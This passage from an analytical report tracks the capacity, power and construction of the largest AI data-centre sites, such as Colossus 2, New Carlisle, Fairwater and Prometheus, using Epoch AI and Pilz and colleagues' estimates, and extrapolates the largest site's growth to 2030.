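| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (both likely) | 370,000 | 388,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 470,000 | 471,000 |
| 27 February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 490,000 | 419,000 (no record) |
| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 | 686,000 |
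| 28 May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 | 419,000 (no record) |
| 14 June 2026 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (both likely) | 740,000 (no record) | 769,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.1 million (expected 1 July) | 1,112,000 |
| 30 November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | none | 1,475,000 |

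Epoch AI lists each site's current users for the site's whole history, so it shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in 2024, even though Anthropic didn't sign for that site until May 2026.

The growth in the table is much more certain than the order of the leading sites. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its capacity estimates for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, and 80 percent of its dates to be within three months. Fairwater Atlanta's first record exceeded New Carlisle's previous one by a factor of 1.29, which is within that margin. Its second record stood for one day before Colossus 2 passed it, but either date could be off by months, so the order of the two is uncertain.

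New Carlisle's first record is also doubtful. Epoch AI dated the opening of the first seven buildings to June 2025 because their roofs had been finished for more than five months. The first direct confirmation was the Amazon executive's statement on 17 October that the chips were running, and by then Fairwater Atlanta had probably taken the lead. Colossus 1 had grown to about 276,000 H100e in July, so it may have kept the record all summer if Amazon's buildings opened a few months later than Epoch AI estimated.

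The start of the series has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* now puts the site at 101,000 H100e. If Google already had all of that capacity in August 2024, Colossus 1 only matched it in September and did not clearly lead until February 2025. Papillion runs three older types of Google's TPU chips and has 237 megawatts of IT power, while Colossus 1 supplied the same computing with 139 megawatts.

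Epoch AI thinks its listing has probably missed at least one site that was once the largest. It estimated that the listing covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. But it searched for the largest sites first, so it doubts there are many bigger ones it hasn't listed.

### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI opened its first large site in about four months, mainly because it didn't have to put up a building. It took over a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 H100s to 2 September, 131 days later. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* gives 122 days. The companies at New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta, which started from bare land, took about 16 and 30 months to open their first buildings.

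By February 2025 the factory held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed. In July xAI added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The B200s make up 13 percent of the site's chips but supply more than a quarter of its computing capacity of 276,000 H100e.

Operating capacity can also fall. In September 2025, satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers while it installed large cooling towers, and that a new substation wasn't yet connected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 H100e and restored the full figure in November, when the substation was expected to begin supplying the building. The site has 340 megawatts of IT power. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, it can draw 300 megawatts from the grid and generate about 198 on site. The total of about 498 megawatts is slightly more than the roughly 476 megawatts the whole facility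 would use under Epoch AI's default overhead.

xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, as The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports, which is why recent listings call the owner SpaceXAI. Three months later Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. Its announcement gave more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's own count of 230,000.

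For Colossus 2, xAI again started with an existing building in Memphis. Land clearing beside it began on 28 February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 GB200 processors were running by 19 October.

According to Cleanview, the site has no grid supply and has about 1,300 megawatts of generating capacity. Its turbines are across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven in mid-2025 after meeting opposition in Memphis. Mississippi regulators then allowed it to run gas turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. Large batteries stand next to the data centre.

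Epoch AI traces three steps in the site's growth:

| Date | Processors added | Total H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |

The evidence for the October step is good. SpaceX's stock-market filing gives the number of processors and the power for them, 210 megawatts. Epoch AI had counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. Elon Musk's posts support the date.

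The evidence for the June increase, which doubled the total, is weaker. SpaceX described the extra 220,000 processors as its next phase of expansion, and The Decoder, working from the same filings, calls them planned. Epoch AI concluded that they were in place based on its calculation that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. That capacity is good evidence that SpaceXAI could have run the processors by June, but it doesn't confirm that they had all arrived.

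Press reports often treat the two Memphis sites as one. Data Centre Magazine gives "Colossus" about 770,000 GPUs in three buildings, while Epoch AI's counts for mid-June 2026 add up to about 670,000. The table's figure of 1,112,000 H100e covers only Colossus 2.

### New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta

Amazon built New Carlisle as a series of nearly identical buildings. Each of the first 16 has about 57 megawatts of IT power and about 43,000 H100e of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon opened seven of these in June 2025, four in December and five the following March, while work continued on the rest. The last two of the original 18 buildings brought the site to 818,000 H100e in October 2026.

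Amazon cools the servers directly with air, so the site doesn't need the rows of chillers or cooling towers that other large sites have outside. The first buildings use Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic is the only listed user.

In June, Epoch AI expected the last two buildings to open that month. It later added four months for testing and unfinished cooling units. The new opening date, 19 October, is still an estimate. On 19 October, Epoch AI's latest satellite image was from 3 June, but its *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log of changes to the listing, recorded the increase as "buildout progress". Such an entry may therefore mean only that an expected opening date has passed.

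Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta is in Fayetteville, Georgia, on a 615-acre campus that the data-centre developer QTS is building. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports that Microsoft was the first tenant to begin operating there, in October 2025. Microsoft rents the buildings but owns the Nvidia GB200 chips in them.

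Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the first land clearing to April 2023, two and a half years before the opening. The site then grew faster because the next buildings were already well under way. The fourth had almost all of its roof when the first two opened. Microsoft's design pairs the buildings, so Epoch AI didn't count the first two until both looked ready. It estimates that the second pair opened in June 2026, doubling the site to 769,000 H100e and 636 megawatts. QTS has built the shells of two more buildings on the campus, but Epoch AI leaves them out because it doesn't know whether Microsoft will rent them.

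Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between the Fairwater sites, meant to let them train one model together. The company lists OpenAI and its own AI teams among the users. It also claims that jobs that used to take several months will take weeks, though the comparison depends on which older system it means.

### Prometheus and the revised record

Meta's Prometheus site runs the length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a mix of weatherproof tents, rented data centres and ordinary Meta buildings, and estimates that they use Nvidia B300 chips. ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure* cites SemiAnalysis's view that Meta can expand faster by renting data centres as well as building them.

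The tents save time because they go up quickly and Meta fits them with factory-assembled power and cooling modules. Meta also left out backup diesel generators, accepting a greater risk of outages in order to build faster (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). Satellite images from 12 March 2026 show that Meta had started a new group of tents in the north of the site. By 18 May, 10 of the 12 northern tents had roofs.

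Supplying electricity took longer, because the tents depend on new gas plants. In its June 2026 series, Epoch AI counted many of the tents as operating before the plants could supply them. On that basis, it credited Prometheus with 760,000 H100e and ranked it as the largest operating site from 28 May.

Epoch AI later revised this history because of new drone footage. An infrared video from 31 August showed heat coming from the roof vents of only four of the six southern tents. About 139 of the 200 megawatts of turbines at the southern plant were running, or 69 percent, close to the 67 percent of tents that appeared to be in use. In the north, the tents looked finished but had no power connection, and a video from 19 August showed no turbines running at the plant meant for them.

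Epoch AI now estimates that Prometheus had 419,000 H100e from January until the end of August and 536,000 after that. New Carlisle had 471,000 in February and 686,000 in May, so Prometheus never held the record. Measured AI reports that Meta has installed more than 500 megawatts of AI computing at Prometheus, while Epoch AI puts the capacity in operation at 471 megawatts. Both figures could be right, since chips can be installed before they have power.

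This also explains why Prometheus was not in the top five on 27 November. It had 536,000 H100e, while the fifth-largest site, Google's campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, had 637,000.

### The ranking in late November 2026

Three days later, Prometheus returned to the Epoch AI ranking in fourth place. The table compares the rankings of 27 and 30 November.

| Site | H100e, 27 November | H100e, 30 November | IT power, 30 November |
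|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | 536,000 (outside top five) | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Google Pryor (North) | 637,000 | outside top five | not in top five |

Prometheus, in Ohio, moved back ahead of Fairwater Atlanta on 30 November 2026 on the basis of a forecast. By early October, Epoch AI had entered that date in its timeline as the point when both gas plants would be fully running and eight more tents could open. It took the date from project documents with phrases such as "late 2026" and "November 2026". Drone images from 8 September showed a full set of turbines at the northern plant, but none were running yet. The forecast increase to 770,000 H100e is plausible, but the resulting lead of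 about 1,000 H100e is far too small to settle which site is larger.

Colossus 2 is the largest site on either date. Its new figure is close to the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier for 2026. But Cleanview counted only 1,300 megawatts of generation at the site, which would just about cover 946 megawatts of IT power plus normal cooling and losses. With the new estimate of 1,246 megawatts of IT power, almost nothing would be left for cooling. Cleanview also reports more capacity under construction, so SpaceXAI may have added turbines. If it hasn't, the new estimate is too high. Second place is also uncertain, because the opening of Abilene's last two buildings is an estimate.

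Estimates for sites outside the top few can change sharply, as they did for Pryor. The June series put Pryor at 310,000 H100e in May 2026. At the end of July, Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* put its operating capacity at 26,000 H100e and projected 763,000 by September. The September version put it at 637,000, with 368 megawatts of IT power.

That works out at about 580 watts per H100e. Epoch AI lists TPU v5p and v5e chips at Pryor. It lists both types among the chips at Papillion, which needs about 2,350 watts per H100e. Even the newer TPU v7 needs about 720 watts per H100e in Epoch AI's estimate for Lake Mariner. The chips listed at Pryor therefore can't provide 637,000 H100e on so little power. Either Google has installed newer chips there or the estimate is too high.

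Google's place in these rankings also depends on how closely its sites are grouped, because it has spread its capacity over many medium-sized campuses. Datacenterrichness reports that Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, hold the top two places in SemiAnalysis's multi-campus ranking. The Columbus cluster has more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, about half of it for AI.

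In Epoch AI's June series, grouping nearby sites would also change which site was the largest. Google's three sites in the Columbus area (Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster) had a total of about 440,000 H100e at the end of October 2025, while Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest single site, had 370,000. Counted as one site, the Google campuses would have been the largest until New Carlisle passed them in December.

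## How fast the largest site has grown, and what the trend gives for 2030

Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e at the start of September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 1,475,000 by the end of November 2026, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI found the same rate from the record sites up to that point. Pilz and colleagues had found slower growth, 2.5 times a year, between 2019 and early 2025. After four and a half years, the faster rate gives a site three and a half times as large as the slower rate does.

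### The estimates side by side

| Source | What it measures | Period | Growth per year | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | 16-bit performance of leading systems | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5 times | 2.4 to 2.7 | 9 months |
| Pilz and colleagues | Facility power of leading systems | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.2 | about a year |
| Pilz and colleagues | Hardware cost of leading systems | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.8 to 2.1 | about a year |
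| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Largest site's H100e | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3 times | 2.3 to 5.1 (simulated) | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Largest site's IT power | August 2024 to June 2026 | 2.3 times | 1.9 to 2.7 | 10 months |

The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals, except for the simulated one. Growth rates convert to doubling times as follows:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth per year)

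Pilz and colleagues started with 389 systems that opened since January 2019. They fitted their trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so they contributed about equally to the growth in total performance.

The researchers' power and cost trends are based on weaker data. Owners had reported the power of only 15 percent of the systems in the dataset, so the researchers calculated the rest from the number and specifications of the chips. They estimated most costs from chip prices, adding allowances for servers and networks and subtracting 15 percent for bulk discounts. They expect 90 percent of the cost figures to be within a factor of about three of the true cost.

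### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 2.5 and 3.3 times a year comes from who owned the machines. Epoch AI's record sites all belong to companies, but the 2019 to 2025 data also include government and university systems. The leading ones grew by only 1.9 times a year, which lowered the overall rate. Company systems alone grew by 2.7 times a year.

Number formats explain some more of the difference. Pilz and colleagues measured their main trend in 16-bit operations, while H100e uses 8-bit ones. When they measured each company system in the fastest format it supported, down to 8-bit, their growth estimate rose to 3.0 times a year. The remaining difference from Epoch AI's 3.3 is well within the uncertainty of the newer estimate.

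The growth estimate also depends on whether the trend follows the ten leading systems or only the largest. According to Pilz and colleagues' list of the largest systems over time, the top system's 16-bit speed grew about sevenfold between June 2019 and June 2024, or 1.5 times a year. Colossus then raised it another eightfold by March 2025. A trend based only on the largest system would therefore differ greatly depending on whether it ended before or after Colossus. Using the top ten smooths out such jumps.

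The unit of measurement changed too, from single AI supercomputers to whole sites. An owner can raise a site's total by opening another building, even if the largest training cluster stays the same size.

### A line through a handful of records

For its June estimate, Epoch AI used only the dates on which the computing capacity of the largest site reached a new high. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those capacities, which assumes that capacity grows by the same factor every year. The fit gave a factor of 3.3 per year.

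Epoch AI reports using ten past records and five projected ones, but it fitted the trend only to the past ones. Its published data lists nine past records, from Google's Papillion site in August 2024 to Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. A line fitted to those nine matches the published one, so the missing tenth makes no practical difference.

The sites' capacities and dates are estimates, so Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations to see how much errors could matter. In each one, it randomly altered the capacities and dates, picked out the record sites again and refitted the line. It used its usual error margins for record sites, a factor of 1.3 and three months, and wider ones for other sites, a factor of 1.5 and six months. The middle 90 percent of the simulated growth rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, equivalent to doubling every five to ten months.

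Epoch AI calls this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval. In its later power study, Epoch AI kept the list of records fixed during the simulations, because choosing them again from altered data favours sites whose figures happened to rise. The June simulations chose them again, so they may have this bias.

The capacity of the largest site rose nearly fifteenfold between September 2024 and November 2026, far more than errors in the estimates could explain. But nine or ten data points are too few to determine whether the true growth rate is closer to 2.5 or 4, or whether growth has recently begun to slow. The points also aren't fully independent, because several come from successive expansions of the same site and each new record must be higher than the last.

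Revisions to the data have so far changed the estimate little. Epoch AI later concluded that Prometheus had never held the record, which removed two of the nine points, and it changed several other capacities. A line fitted to the revised records up to 30 November 2026 gives growth of about 3.2 times a year.

### More power and more computing per watt

A site's computing capacity can grow because it has more power or because its chips do more with each watt. The two rates multiply:

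growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computing per watt

In September, Epoch AI estimated that the largest site's IT power had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024. Computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, so computing per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Extra power accounts for about 1.2 of the roughly 1.7 doublings in computing capacity each year.

Pilz and colleagues found a similar balance for 2019 to 2025, with power doubling about every year and performance about every nine months. They measured performance per watt separately and found that it rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, which they attributed almost entirely to newer chips. Savings on cooling and electrical losses contributed less than 5 percent a year, because modern data centres already waste little power on them.

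Epoch AI's growth rates for computing and power follow different sites, so dividing one by the other gives only an approximate rate for computing per watt. Papillion was the largest site by power until February 2025, although Colossus 1 had overtaken it in computing by September 2024, according to the June series. Papillion's older chips used much more power for the same computing, so the power trend starts from a high base. Comparing Colossus 1 in early September 2024 with Colossus 2 in November 2026 gives faster growth in power, 2.7 times a year, and slower growth in computing per watt, about 1.25 times a year. On that comparison, extra power accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in computing, measured in doublings.

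The power trend uses six records, even fewer than the computing trend, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with altered power figures and dates, which produced growth rates from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. The average simulated rate is lower than the 2.3 times a year from the original data because random date errors tend to flatten the trend line.

### The expected pause

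In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 and that the next record, 2.0 million, would come in October 2027. The trend gives 3.9 million for October 2027.

Colossus 2 has kept growing. In August, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1,824,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2027, and by the end of November Epoch estimated that it had already reached 1,475,000. The June trend line gives 1.4 million for the end of November and about 1.9 million for late February 2027, so the record will stay close to the trend until then if SpaceXAI finishes the expansion on time. The June expectation may still prove right about other sites, but the gap before the next record would shrink from fifteen months to about seven.

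Epoch AI expected growth to return to trend around the end of 2027, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion were due to add capacity. It projected that Cedar Rapids would have 3.5 million H100e in November 2027 and Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. Both projections are below the trend line, which reaches 4.5 million and 5.2 million on those dates, but within its 90 percent prediction interval. Hyperion's is just above the bottom of the interval for January 2028, which runs from about 3.6 million to 7.6 million.

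Epoch AI expected the record-setting sites due by early 2027 to have roughly as much power as the trend predicts, but the three due in the first half of 2028 to have only about half as much as predicted. The largest of those three would have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in May 2028, compared with about 4,600 on the trend line.

More efficient chips could make up part of the difference. If Hyperion ran 3.7 million H100e on the 1,676 megawatts that Epoch AI projected in September, it would use about 450 watts per H100e, compared with about 850 at Colossus 2. Returning to the trend in computing therefore depends on chips far more efficient than those now running at the largest site.

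Epoch AI also found that two trend lines fit the past and projected power records better than one. Power grows by a factor of 2.3 a year in the past records and 1.5 a year in the projected ones, which means the projected records double about every 20 months. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because the second line is fitted to only five projected records and their dates could change.

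### The arithmetic for the end of 2030

Mid-2026 to the end of 2030 is four and a half years. Starting from the 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2, the calculation is:

capacity at the end of 2030 = 1.1 million × (growth per year)^4.5

If the largest site's computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, it multiplies by about 215 and reaches about 240 million H100e. At a factor of 2.5 a year, it multiplies by about 62 and reaches about 70 million. The table also shows the ends of the simulated range and the same calculation for IT power, starting from 946 megawatts.

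| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Largest site at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | Low end of simulated computing growth | 47 million H100e |
| 2.5 times | Pilz and colleagues' performance trend | 70 million H100e |
| 3.3 times | Epoch AI's computing trend | 240 million H100e |
| 5.1 times | High end of simulated computing growth | 1.7 billion H100e |
| 1.5 times | Low end of simulated power growth, and Epoch AI's second line | 6 GW of IT power |
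| 2.0 times | Pilz and colleagues' power trend | 21 GW of IT power |
| 2.3 times | Epoch AI's power trend | 40 GW of IT power |
| 2.9 times | High end of simulated power growth | 114 GW of IT power |

These results are arithmetic, not forecasts, because the formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate regardless of electricity supplies, chip production or demand. It also compounds any error in the rate, which is why the highest computing figure is about 36 times the lowest. Epoch AI extended its trend line only to April 2028, so that the projection would cover about as much time as the data. Continuing to the end of 2030 means projecting four and a half years from less than two years of records.

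The result also depends on the starting point. Colossus 2's expansion in June 2026 put it well above the trend line, which stood at about 0.88 million H100e on 1 July. At growth of 3.3 times a year, starting from the line instead of the site lowers the 2030 figure from 240 million H100e to about 190 million. Starting from Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100e at the end of November gives nearly the same figure as starting from the line.

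Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100e of AI chips worldwide through 2025. A single site with 70 million H100e, the lower of the two main results, would have more than three times that amount, and one with 240 million, the higher result, would have about twelve times.

Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's trend would put the largest site's IT power at about 26 gigawatts in the same month, or roughly 32 to 40 gigawatts of facility power, which is about four times their projection. Pilz and colleagues started from the 300-megawatt Colossus of March 2025, and by mid-2026 the largest site was already larger than they had projected for that date. Epoch AI's trend also assumes faster growth, which widens the gap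 by 2030.

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading system in June 2026 would have 500,000 H100e and 300,000 chips, and would need 600 megawatts. That month Colossus 2 had an estimated 1,112,000 H100e and about 440,000 chips, and would need about 1,320 megawatts at Epoch AI's default overhead. The trend clearly underestimated the largest site, although the comparison is rough because the projection uses 16-bit performance and describes a single system. They described their method as simplistic and suitable only for rough estimates.

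### Whether the trend can hold

The computing used for the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, according to Pilz and colleagues, partly because the runs became 1.4 times longer each year. If runs kept lengthening at that rate, the largest would last about 16 months by 2030, longer than researchers consider worthwhile. To keep increasing training computing at the same pace, developers would eventually have to expand their hardware faster than before.

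A site begun in 2028 could still be the largest by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years, so the disappointing power projections for 2028 don't determine how large sites will be by the end of 2030. Uptime Intelligence (2026), which analyses digital infrastructure, found that the planned power of newly proposed data centres and campuses over 100 megawatts was still growing at a record pace in the first half of 2026. The largest proposals would generate all their own electricity, which would avoid the wait for a grid connection. However, many of the newly proposed sites may never be built.

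Electricity is the biggest obstacle. Pilz and colleagues thought a 2-gigawatt system in 2028 was likely feasible, which fits the sites Epoch AI expects that year. They were much more doubtful about 9 gigawatts in 2030, because that is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no known industrial facility needs so much. A company would have to obtain permits, scarce electrical equipment and the consent of local residents for a single site.

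Epoch AI's power trend gives a far larger figure for 2030 of 40 gigawatts of IT power, or 48 to 60 gigawatts for the whole facility, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI puts peak electricity demand at about 31 gigawatts for New York State and 19 gigawatts for the Netherlands. It is very hard to believe that a single site will need more power than either of them by 2030.

Reaching 240 million H100e would also require computing per watt to improve about fivefold in four and a half years. If it improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, the site would need about 55 gigawatts of IT power.

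Chip supply looks like less of a constraint, at least for the slower trend. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the world will produce 7.4 million to 144 million AI chips in 2030, depending on how fast factories expand. If performance per chip keeps improving 1.6 times a year, 70 million H100e would take about 3 million chips and 240 million H100e would take about 11 million. Those 11 million chips would be more than a year's world output at the low end of the production range and about 8 percent of it at the high end.

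The evidence is mixed on whether financing will limit growth. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate barrier to growth in frontier computing. Two months earlier, it had found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on reserves to keep spending at that rate. At Epoch AI's standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 40-gigawatt site would cost about $1.5 trillion. By comparison, OpenAI's original plan for the whole Stargate programme was to spend up to $500 billion over four years.

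Slower growth fits the known projects better. If the largest site has 2,263 megawatts of IT power in May 2028 and then grows 1.5 times a year, it would have about 6.6 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Facility power would be 8 to 10 gigawatts, close to the 9 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues projected for mid-2030. If computing per watt improves 1.34 times a year from the level at Colossus 2, the site would hold about 29 million H100e. This is also an extrapolation and relies on Epoch AI's weakest growth estimate, but it doesn't require one site to use more electricity than New York State.

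Developers may also stop needing ever larger sites. Pilz and colleagues expected power shortages to lead them to train models across several locations, and datacenterrichness describes this as a growing industry focus. The largest site could then stop growing while the computing power available for a single training run continued to increase.

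## US sites under construction and due by 2028

At the end of November 2026, at least eleven US sites under construction were each due to have about 850 megawatts or more of IT power when finished. Three of them were already running, with a combined 2.65 gigawatts, and completing all eleven would add 12.8 gigawatts. By comparison, the 99 sites on Epoch AI's worldwide list had 15.7 gigawatts at the time.

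| Site | Chip owner | User | Operating IT power | End-state IT power | End-state H100e | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (both likely) | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million | Q2 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | Q1 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | 0 | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | Q4 2028 |
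| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 0 | 1,632 MW | 4.1 million | Q1 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million | Q1 2027 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 0 | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | Q4 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Meta (speculative) | Meta (speculative) | 0 | 1,133 MW | 2.3 million | Q4 2027 |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google (speculative) | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 0 | 1,006 MW | 2.0 million | Q4 2027 |
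| Stargate Michigan | Oracle | OpenAI | 0 | 988 MW | 2.9 million | Q4 2028 |
| Stargate Wisconsin | Oracle | OpenAI | 0 | about 930 MW | 2.6 million | Q4 2028 |
| Stargate Milam, Texas | SoftBank | OpenAI | 0 | 857 MW | 2.5 million | Q4 2028 |

The five largest end-state figures match Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November. Most of the others come from profiles of single sites, such as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, written since May. For Stargate Wisconsin, the table converts Epoch AI's April figure of 1.3 gigawatts of facility power using the default overhead of 1.4. The table is incomplete. Google's site at Fort Wayne, Indiana, for which Epoch AI projected 1.4 million H100e in April 2028, may also belong in it.

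Ranking the sites by computing capacity instead of power puts Stargate New Mexico first, with 13 percent more H100e than Fairwater Wisconsin on 23 percent less power. Epoch AI based its capacity figure for New Mexico on the trend in chip efficiency, which works out at about 340 watts per H100e, while Colossus 2 needs about 850 watts. The power figures are therefore safer to compare.

### The new campuses

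Microsoft describes Fairwater Wisconsin, in Mount Pleasant, as its most powerful data centre yet. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, one building has been running since April 2026. A second should open in February 2027, bringing the site to 737 megawatts. Nine more buildings should open in May 2028.

Meta's Hyperion occupies a tract in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, more than three times the size of New York's Central Park. Meta says the cluster will eventually reach 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects only 1,632 megawatts of IT power, because Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Holly Ridge site alone will reach 5 gigawatts. Meta has announced the rest of that capacity, but it is not under construction.

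Stargate New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter, is in Santa Teresa, near the Mexican border. The developer, STACK Infrastructure, plans four large buildings. Up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, will power them. By June 2026, workers had graded building pads and begun structural work on the main buildings but had not finished any roofs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

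Crusoe is building the Goodnight campus in Claude, Texas. The first two buildings resemble those at Abilene. Google has confirmed to Cleanview that it is developing the campus with Crusoe, though Epoch AI calls Google's role speculative. Four of the six buildings will have a grid connection, and the other two will run entirely on gas turbines. Cleanview puts the gas plant's capacity at 933 megawatts.

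The computing estimate for Goodnight is less certain. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* lists Nvidia chips, although Google mostly uses its own TPUs. If the site used Google's TPU v7, which Epoch AI estimates needs 720 watts per H100e, it would have about 1.4 million H100e when finished instead of 2.0 million.

The developer QTS is building seven buildings in two phases in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. QTS (2025) announced a $10 billion investment, while Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $42.9 billion. Most of the difference is probably the cost of chips and servers, which the tenant would normally buy. Land, buildings and utility works make up about $13.6 billion of Epoch AI's estimate.

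The remaining Stargate sites are at an earlier stage. In April, Epoch AI saw a partly roofed first building at Shackelford and foundations in Michigan. A few weeks earlier, it had seen steel framing and roofing at Milam. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* describes two half-roofed buildings at Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, and a third with half its foundation laid.

### From cleared land to a running gigawatt

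Contractors clear and level the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof. They then fit cooling equipment and backup generators, connect the power, install the chips and test everything together. On a large campus, these steps overlap, with one building in testing while the next is still a concrete slab.

Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* traces the site's construction from January 2025, when land clearing began. Nine months later, Building 1 had a roof and chillers, Buildings 2 and 3 were partly roofed, and Buildings 4 and 5 had foundations. By April 2026, the shells of the first three buildings looked complete. About 8,500 people were then working on the site each day, near the expected peak, according to Corridor Business Journal's *QTS data center project will put Cedar Rapids on ‘cutting edge’* (2026).

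In a satellite image from October 2026, the first three buildings had all their chillers, but many cars and trucks were still parked beside them. Epoch AI took this as a sign of testing and expected the buildings to open on 31 December. If they do, Building 1 will have taken 14 months to go from finished roof to operation, compared with the 150 days Epoch AI assumes by default. Opening three buildings as one phase probably explains some of the difference.

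The chips can be installed fairly quickly. Oracle began delivering server racks to the first building at Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to install about 50,000 chips there.

The time from land clearing to the first running building was 8 months at Colossus 2 (which began with an existing building), 16 months at both New Carlisle and Abilene, and 33 months at Fairwater Wisconsin. Epoch AI expects it to be 19 months at Goodnight and 24 at Shackelford. For Shackelford, Epoch AI adds six months to each completion date in Texas building filings to allow for installing and testing equipment.

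In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. The lower figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which took about 1.3 years according to Epoch AI's later estimates. New Carlisle took 2.1 years and Abilene probably 2.4. The upper figure was also too low, because Fairwater Atlanta had been under construction for about 3.6 years by the end of November 2026 and hadn't reached a gigawatt.

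These durations are approximate, because Epoch AI dates a milestone from the first image or document that supports it, and a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by then. Colossus 2, for example, went from about 0.7 to 1.3 gigawatts of facility power in one step of Epoch AI's timeline, so it may have passed 1 gigawatt somewhat before the recorded date.

### What holds a site up

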